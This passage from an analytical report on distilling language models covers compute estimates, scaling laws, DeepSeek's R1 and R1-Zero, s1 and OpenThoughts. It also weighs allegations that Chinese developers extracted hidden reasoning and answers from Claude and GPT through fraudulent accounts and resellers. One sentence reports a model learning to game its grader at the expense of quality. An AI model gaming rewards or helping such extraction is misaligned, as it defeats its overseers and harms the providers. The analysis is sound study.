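The second case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from the full-size versions. Their speed makes it plausible that they have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. A vote between two chat answers is also the kind of test that misled people in 2023.

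The two cases use different units, and Epoch AI was unsure how either converts into compute. By the rule above, a model of the same size trained on one-sixth as many tokens uses one-sixth the compute. A model with several times fewer parameters needs several times less compute if it trains on the same number of tokens. But OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens it used to train its mini models, or how much the teacher contributed to their training.

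Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation can let a developer get very close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The factor of ten comes from the gap Epoch AI was trying to explain. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. A factor of six would shrink it to about 1.7-fold.

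That calculation overstates how much distillation helps, because the tenfold gap is in total spending and the saving applies mainly to the final training run. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute on experiments than on final runs. A developer that distils still has to work out which data and settings suit its own model, and the teacher model's answers only partly help with that.

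Epoch AI lists several caveats to its estimate:

- Small students lose ability, as the table of R1 students shows. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.
- Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.
- A leading developer can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. A follower then has to learn from an older or weaker model.
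- Distillation can't easily account for all of a model's reasoning ability, because the student also needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

The third caveat matters most for who can stay near the frontier. A developer can use distillation to make training several times more efficient and still fall further behind if the teacher model it has access to is a year old.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

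*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on how the teacher's and student's compute interact. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used strict distillation throughout the student's pre-training. They measured quality by cross-entropy, the model's average prediction error on ordinary text, where lower is better.

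Their formula for the student's error is

L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

where

g = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

- L_T is the teacher's error.
- N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S the number of tokens it trains on.
- L̃_S is the error that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens.
- The remaining letters are positive constants, which the team fitted to its experiments.

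The student's error is thus the teacher's error plus a shortfall. The term in brackets reduces the shortfall when the student is larger or trains for longer. The factor g increases the shortfall when the teacher is better, because a strong teacher is harder for a weak student to imitate.

A better teacher therefore makes fewer errors itself, but the student falls further short of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student taught by a teacher with an error of 2.8 has a shortfall of 0.05, for an error of 2.85. With a better teacher, at 2.4, the same student's shortfall might be 0.2 and its error 2.6. With a still better teacher, at 2.1, the shortfall might grow to 0.6 and the student's error would be 2.7, worse than with the second teacher. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The fitted formula predicted the students' errors to within about 1%.

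Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's error, so the formula has no separate terms for them. A huge, badly trained teacher is no better than a small one with the same error, and it takes more compute to run.

The capacity gap for a given student also varies with the training budget. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a bigger budget changes which teacher works best. A developer with little compute may therefore do best with a mediocre teacher, while one with plenty can use a stronger teacher. The setting differs from fine-tuning on traces, but this effect may help explain why Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from the stronger R1.

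Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is worth the compute. With the usual approximation that running a model takes two operations per parameter per token and training it takes six, their formula for the total cost becomes

compute ≈ 6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

The first term is the cost of training the student. The second is the cost of running the teacher, with N_T parameters, over the student's tokens. The third is the cost of training the teacher on its own D_T tokens. (For small models the team used a more exact expression, because the approximation leaves out some of the work.)

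If the developer has to train the teacher too and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better model up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. A developer that distils a competitor's model is in the second situation, because the competitor has already trained the teacher.

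These results support the general picture, but they don't show how much compute distillation saves for models like the R1 students. The experiments measured prediction error on web text and didn't test reasoning, and nobody knows whether the same constants hold for models many times larger. Most outsiders also can't use the method, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for every token of pre-training, which commercial APIs don't provide.

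### A compute account for the 32-billion-parameter student

The same cost rules show where the compute for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student went.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating the examples | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3 × 10^20 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion | 8 × 10^20 |

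Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens as the size of the pre-training dataset for the whole Qwen2.5 family. The calculation assumes that the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of it once. If it was trained on only half, the first line would fall to 1.7 × 10^24, with little effect on what follows.

The other two lines need more correction. DeepSeek fine-tuned for two or three passes over the data, so that step took between 1.7 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The line for generating examples counts only the answers that DeepSeek kept, and it must have thrown many away. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating the dataset took 5,000 H800 GPU hours, which allows us to calculate an upper limit. An H800 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 5,000 hours at full speed would come to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Chips run far below their rated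 speed when they generate text, so the real figure was probably much lower.

Even with three passes and that upper limit, the distillation came to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.6% of the compute used for pre-training. The fine-tuning alone came to less than 0.1%. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, pre-training the base model would cost about $2.4 million and three passes of fine-tuning would cost less than $2,000.

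The student's total training compute is therefore almost the same with and without distillation, and about the same as the teacher's. DeepSeek pre-trained the model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Alibaba used for the student's base model.

The student's developer saved the compute used for the teacher's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that came before R1, and another 41,000 to train R1 itself. Three passes of fine-tuning on the 32-billion-parameter student would take about 2,300 H800-hours if the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed. The fine-tuned student scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME and three on MATH, but was nine points behind on GPQA.

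Distillation therefore saves compute by adding more ability per operation. A fraction of a percent more compute raised a base model's AIME score well above DeepSeek-V3's, though the two models had a similar amount of pre-training. But so little compute is enough only when someone has already trained the base model. In this case, Alibaba had trained it and published the weights. A developer that starts from such a model needs no more compute than the last two lines of the table show.

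Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write part of its base model's pre-training data and to filter the rest, so DeepSeek's model was, strictly speaking, the last of the student's several teachers. The table leaves out the compute Alibaba spent on those earlier models.

### Doing without a teacher

R1-Zero is the best-known evidence that a developer can get this kind of reasoning without a teacher. DeepSeek trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. At each step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers. Training then made an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for its question and less likely if it scored below.

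Over 10,400 steps, this adds up to about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. As training went on, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check and correct its own work without being shown how.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it scored 46.6 on a test of following instructions, against 83.3 for R1. To fix these problems, DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand example traces. The company says these came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style.

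After DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the examples alone, it scored 59.0% on AIME. That was far above R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% but well below its final 77.9%. DeepSeek attributed the shortfall to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks then raised the score to 74.0%. On GPQA, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, higher than the final R1's 71.5%. The examples provided a quick start and a more readable style, but R1-Zero reached similar scores in maths and science without them.

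If a developer with a good base model, enough hard questions and an automatic checker can get this far alone, losing access to stronger models would slow it down but not stop it. It would mostly need more compute to make up the difference. In the previous section's example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. With 64 attempts the chance rises to 47%, but this takes eight times the compute. The developer can fine-tune the model on its own successes and repeat the process until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work well. It can also pay human experts to write worked solutions, as American developers already do, though these cost far more than a model's answers.

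R1-Zero is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because its base model was trained on some text from other models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages in the pre-training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't add them on purpose. The same data contained a lot of mathematical working and code, which gave the model plausible first attempts to build on. The experiment shows that a developer can skip fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, but not what would have happened with a base model that had never seen another model's text.

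DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also worked in fields where a program can check the answer. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek could not build a reliable automatic reward, so it used human-labelled examples. It kept the reinforcement learning there to a few hundred steps, because the model learned to raise its scores from the grader at the expense of quality. A stronger model's answers remain harder to replace as training data for these tasks.

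Reinforcement learning without a teacher took much more compute than fine-tuning on traces, but much less than pre-training. Even if DeepSeek's chips had run at full rated speed, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours would come to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 11% of the compute used to train the base model. In early 2025, a developer that distilled and one that did its own reinforcement learning would therefore have ended up with nearly the same training compute, and a compute threshold could hardly have distinguished them.

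That may be changing because, as Lambert notes, developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. A student that could skip this stage would save more compute than the R1 students did, but Lambert says a student still needs a lot of reinforcement learning of its own.

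## The allegations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

American companies and government agencies have accused at least eight Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of American models without permission. A company that sells access to a model can see the requests it receives and sometimes work out who sent them. It usually can't see what the customer did with the answers, or how much another model improved as a result, so the evidence about who sent requests is much better than the evidence about what they gained.

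### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, OpenAI accused the company of tricking its API into revealing reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from customers. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, raised the issue publicly the same month, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

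DeepSeek's answer is in its R1 paper, which Nature published in 2025 after peer review. According to the paper, R1's first example traces came from R1-Zero, and OpenAI's answers got into the pre-training data only by accident. R1-Zero's test scores make the first claim plausible. But peer reviewers judge whether a paper's methods support its claims and don't normally inspect a company's API bills or full training data, so DeepSeek's account, like OpenAI's, is unaudited.

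Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, cited DeepSeek's paper as evidence against the company because it describes using external data. This is weak evidence because nearly every developer trains on external data and can do so without prompting a rival's model.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the same committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and of using new, disguised methods to get past its defences. Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter, adds that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI now claimed that DeepSeek had kept taking outputs for another year while preparing its next major model. DeepSeek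 can't refute this newer claim with its paper on R1.

### Anthropic's counts

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. An exchange is presumably one prompt and its reply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies got access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

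Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A reseller's ordinary customers might also switch quickly to a new model, so this is at most suggestive. The staff identifications would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic's post includes no logs or account records, and the one prompt it prints is an approximation.

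Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. In its post, the company uses these findings to defend American export controls on chips, arguing that China's progress doesn't show that the controls have failed.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. It counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven developers and gave counts for five. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the number of days in the period.

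| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations itself. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report.

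All of these counts come from the accuser, and no outsider has audited them. The two figures for Alibaba illustrate the uncertainty. They cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. The June figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the later figure must have taken place after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily traffic, or Anthropic missed a lot of it the first time. Missing some disguised accounts would be unsurprising, but it would mean that the count depends heavily on how the accuser decides who controls each account.

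An exchange is also not the same as a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the results for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Xiaomi used some of its exchanges to grade answers.

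The September report makes claims about training as well as requests. It says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models, and that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor its training runs. When a developer asks Claude for help with a training run, Anthropic can see unusually clearly what the data was for. That would be the best evidence in the dispute, but outsiders can't check it.

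### The American government's advisory

The broadest accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September. It names six companies. Five are also in Anthropic's report, and the sixth is StepFun, a Shanghai developer. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data.

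The agencies may have got much of their information from the American companies, since those companies hold the records of requests. The advisory may therefore not be independent confirmation of what Anthropic and OpenAI had said.

It also says that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but most of those models didn't exist when R1 came out.

| Release | DeepSeek's models | Some of the alleged teachers |
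|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| May 2025 | R1 update | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the V3 name throughout 2025, and V3.2 came out late enough to have been trained on outputs from all twelve. But R1's last update came before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is too late for a period ending in mid-2025, however that is interpreted.

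The agencies most likely merged several campaigns and several DeepSeek models into one list. That makes the advisory a poor guide to which teacher trained which student, though it wouldn't mean that the agencies invented the campaigns. The list of Moonshot's teachers is also odd. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, and GPT-3, a 2020 model that was of very little use as a teacher by mid-2025.

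### Who taught Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives the date as 16 July. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 17 July and says Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

Within days Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers complained about the lack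 of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations instead.

In September the two main accusers gave different accounts of K3's training. The advisory says that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data extracted from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. Anthropic's report doesn't mention this. It says that the campaigns targeted its Opus models, a tier below Fable, and that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The report describes only one distillation case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, in which Zhipu sought Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up.

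As Fable's operator, Anthropic should know best who used it. But Anthropic can report only the use it detects, and Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller. The agencies might also have their own sources.

Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks, on 9 June, 37 days before the earlier of the two release dates for K3. Five weeks is far too short to collect the data and pre-train a model of K3's size, but it may be long enough for some final fine-tuning. If Fable did contribute to K3, it probably did so late in training and to particular skills.

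OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, starting at a low volume in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July the company saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. It eventually found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts, and says it had stopped them all by 28 July. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but wasn't sure whether the rest was related.

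Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI's post offers no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the post also omits how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted and how many of the users had ties to Moonshot.

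Independent researchers confirmed that this kind of extraction was possible by recovering hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported the weakness to the companies. They ran their tests in early July, around when OpenAI's record of the campaign begins, so an extraction attempt alone isn't proof that a competitor was responsible.

Even if OpenAI is right about Moonshot, this campaign can't have contributed much to K3. The surge came a week after Moonshot had unveiled the model and no more than three days before the weights were due. It was also small. Lambert, whose estimates are discussed below, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Even if all 16,000 requests succeeded and each yielded 25,000 tokens, the total would be 400 million, compared with the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Any benefit is more likely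 to have gone to a later model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese papers

In October, The Information, a technology news site, reported on two later models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash. People with direct knowledge told the site that both relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* adds that none of the three companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

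DeepSeek released its update on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began giving customers access to Astra. If the report is right, a developer can use a new teacher model's outputs in roughly the time that Moonshot would have had with Fable. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the report. Its credibility depends heavily on where the anonymous sources work. Someone inside Moonshot would know what the training used, while someone at an American company would mostly know about requests.

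Some of the strongest evidence comes from Chinese researchers describing their own work. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the Reuters review of Chinese documents, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

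Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* lists two more cases from the review. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in several languages. In February 2026, academics and employees of the Chinese company Meituan described using GPT-4o to help train small models that coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

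The people who did the training signed these papers, so nobody needs to attribute anonymous traffic. The papers establish that the practice exists, including inside Alibaba. But the Shanghai project used thousands of examples, far fewer than the millions of exchanges Anthropic alleges, and a research paper doesn't show what a company put into its flagship model.

### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. The ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation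 as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that collecting outputs in this way could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against actual theft, according to an American official quoted by Reuters. It made no concrete commitments. In public and in private, Beijing mostly argued that distillation is legitimate, which does not settle whether Moonshot or DeepSeek ran thousands of fake accounts.

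The complaint about a double standard has some merit. According to Interconnects, American academics and makers of open models used to worry a great deal about terms of service that forbid training competing models on a provider's outputs. The worry faded in 2024, and no provider took action against these smaller developers.

A related counter-charge is that American firms also take from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models and concludes that the borrowing goes both ways. It does, but the Chinese developers of those models invited others to build on them by publishing the weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI allege that Chinese companies used disguised accounts to access models whose owners had barred them.

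### When a model calls itself Claude

Chinese models sometimes tell users that they are Claude or ChatGPT. This is some evidence of copying, but not the proof that many take it to be, because it can happen in at least three ways.

A model may call itself Claude because its developer deliberately trained it on Claude's answers. It may also have picked up the name from the web, where people post many conversations with Claude, or from a dataset that somebody else compiled. Or the user may actually be talking to Claude. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded requests to Claude, some customers who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model got Claude's answers.

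For an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can rule out the third explanation by downloading the weights and running them offline. Telling the other two apart is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of models deliberately trained on Claude's answers would give the wrong name, as would 20% of models that only picked up stray text. Someone who initially thought the two histories equally likely should, after seeing a wrong name, raise the probability of deliberate training from 50% to 67%, which is well short of proof.

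A model that gives the right name proves even less, since a developer can delete or replace every mention of Claude before training. The advisory says that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product. Answers collected that way might contain MiniMax's name without any editing.

It is hard to tell from shared phrasing and mistakes whether one model learned from the other or both learned from the same third source.

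### How much the outputs contributed

The advisory calls distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies wanted the data, but the data may have helped only a little. Anthropic's February post makes a weaker claim, that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

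Lambert's reply to that post, in Interconnects, addressed only the February figures. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, based on an assumed length per exchange. For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, had about 20 billion tokens. He concluded that data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model's later training but wasn't a crucial factor in what these companies could do.

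Later figures undercut Lambert's judgement of DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to the company, about 80 times the February total. By Lambert's method, that would be 120 to 300 billion tokens. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would be 230 to 575 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. Alibaba's total would be up to a fifth the size of Qwen2.5's pre-training dataset.

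These totals are probably much too high as measures of training data. A programming assistant resends much of the same conversation with every request, so many of the tokens would be duplicates, and some of the exchanges were used for grading, cleaning data or serving customers. The assumed length may also be wrong. The advisory describes "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, suggests about a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, the February exchanges would total about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's dataset, and the September figure for Alibaba would be about 150 billion.

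The amount of data is a crude guide to its value. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse for reasons that were hard to predict. But a small dataset can improve a student a lot in a narrow field, as the 6,000 answers in the 2023 imitation experiment did. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than these developers collected. It hasn't said how large the gains were, so it is hard to say whether they would amount to weeks of progress or a year.

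The word "core" still seems too strong. The leading companies in the dispute pre-train their own models and run their own large-scale reinforcement learning, and their published research shows that they are good at both. None of the allegations concerns a small firm that got near the frontier mainly by copying. This is an important gap in the evidence for estimating the number of potential releasers, because the accused developers would already be strong candidates without a closed model to learn from.

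Lambert gives a more convincing explanation of why Chinese developers distill American models. A Chinese developer may have more money than it can spend on chips, because export controls limit what it can buy. Paying for an American model's answers gives it the benefit of extra computing, and getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. On this view, distillation relieves a shortage of compute but doesn't replace the rest of the work of developing a model.

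### What the gap between American and Chinese models can show

People on both sides point to how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so the lag can be measured as the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. In early 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

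A short, fairly steady lag is what one would expect if Chinese developers waited for each American model and then trained on its outputs. But developers that simply had less compute would also trail by a steady interval. Suppose that capability depends only on compute, that everyone's compute grows by a factor g each year, and that the follower has 1/k as much as the leader. The lag in years is then

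ln k / ln g

If compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, as Kumar and Manning estimate, a follower with a bit less than half the leader's compute (k = 2.3) would trail by seven months without copying anything, and one with a tenth would trail by about 20 months. If the follower really has only a tenth and still trails by just seven months, something else must be making up for a factor of about 4.4 in compute.

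Distillation could supply all of that, if Epoch AI's guess about the saving is right. But several other explanations would fit the same number:

- Chinese industry sources credit better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax, while Washington gives distillation much of the credit.
- CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an American think tank that regards distillation as a serious threat, also lists smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers make up for the shortage. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips when he accused it of distillation, and each charge weakens the other as an explanation of K3.
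- Lambert says Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. Part of the factor of 4.4 may not exist.

If a Chinese model overtook the American frontier, that would not prove its developer had worked independently, because a student model can outperform the best public version of its teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

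A sudden loss of access would be a better test. If distillation is the core of these companies' development, their progress should slow sharply when they can no longer collect answers from frontier models. Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. But the developers reportedly switched to OpenAI's models, and in November the US government announced tighter limits on chip sales to China. If the developers now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is less distillation or fewer chips.

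## Learning from open models and published reasoning traces

A developer shut out of Claude and GPT can still learn from open-weight models. It can download one, run it on its own or rented chips, and save everything the model writes, including the full reasoning trace. The original developer can't see the requests, limit them or cut off access. The hardware is expensive. Thinking Machines' open-weight model Inkling runs on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, or eight in a compressed version, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Hosting companies also sell access to such models, and some research teams publish the reasoning traces they have collected so that others can train on them without running a teacher model.

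### What the licences allow

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. The licence doesn't mention a model's outputs, but DeepSeek's release notes explicitly allow people to distil R1 into other language models.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were stricter, barring people from using the models' outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta replaced the ban with a requirement that developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's outputs begin its name with "Llama". This costs nothing, but a company building its own brand may prefer to train on the outputs of a model without that requirement. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence, like the MIT licence, puts no limit on training with the outputs.

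### s1: a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how little data a student needs. They collected 59,029 questions, most of them in maths, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to answer each one. Gemini is a closed model, but its API returned the reasoning as well as the answer. The team then cut the set to 1,000 examples:

1. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions.
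2. They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, which left 24,496.
3. They sampled from 50 fields, favouring questions with long reasoning traces.

Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the price at a few tens of dollars. The team made five passes over the examples' 4.7 million tokens, which comes to about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Pre-training the base model took almost a million times as much compute.

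The student's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The team raised these scores to 56.7% and 59.6% by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking, which uses more compute per answer. Only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the training set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pre-training, and that the examples only activated the ability.

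The price of a few tens of dollars covers only the final run, not the roughly 210 million tokens of Gemini's reasoning, the use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the Qwen models' attempts, or the comparison runs. One comparison run, on all 59,000 examples, took 394 GPU-hours and scored 53.3% on AIME, one more correct answer out of 30 than the run on 1,000 examples. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave 36.7%, which suggests that the result depended mostly on which questions were chosen.

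s1 learned from Gemini, a closed model. A week after releasing it, the team generated new traces for the same 1,000 questions with R1, an open model, and repeated the training. The new student, s1.1, performed at least as well as s1. Without the "Wait" trick, it solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, while s1 had solved 8. On GPQA it scored 60.6%.

### OpenThoughts: a public dataset

The OpenThoughts project, whose data-selection experiments are discussed earlier, prioritized the quantity of data. The table shows how its 7-billion-parameter student models improved with each dataset, starting with an earlier dataset from the startup Bespoke Labs.

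| Student | Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 31.8% |
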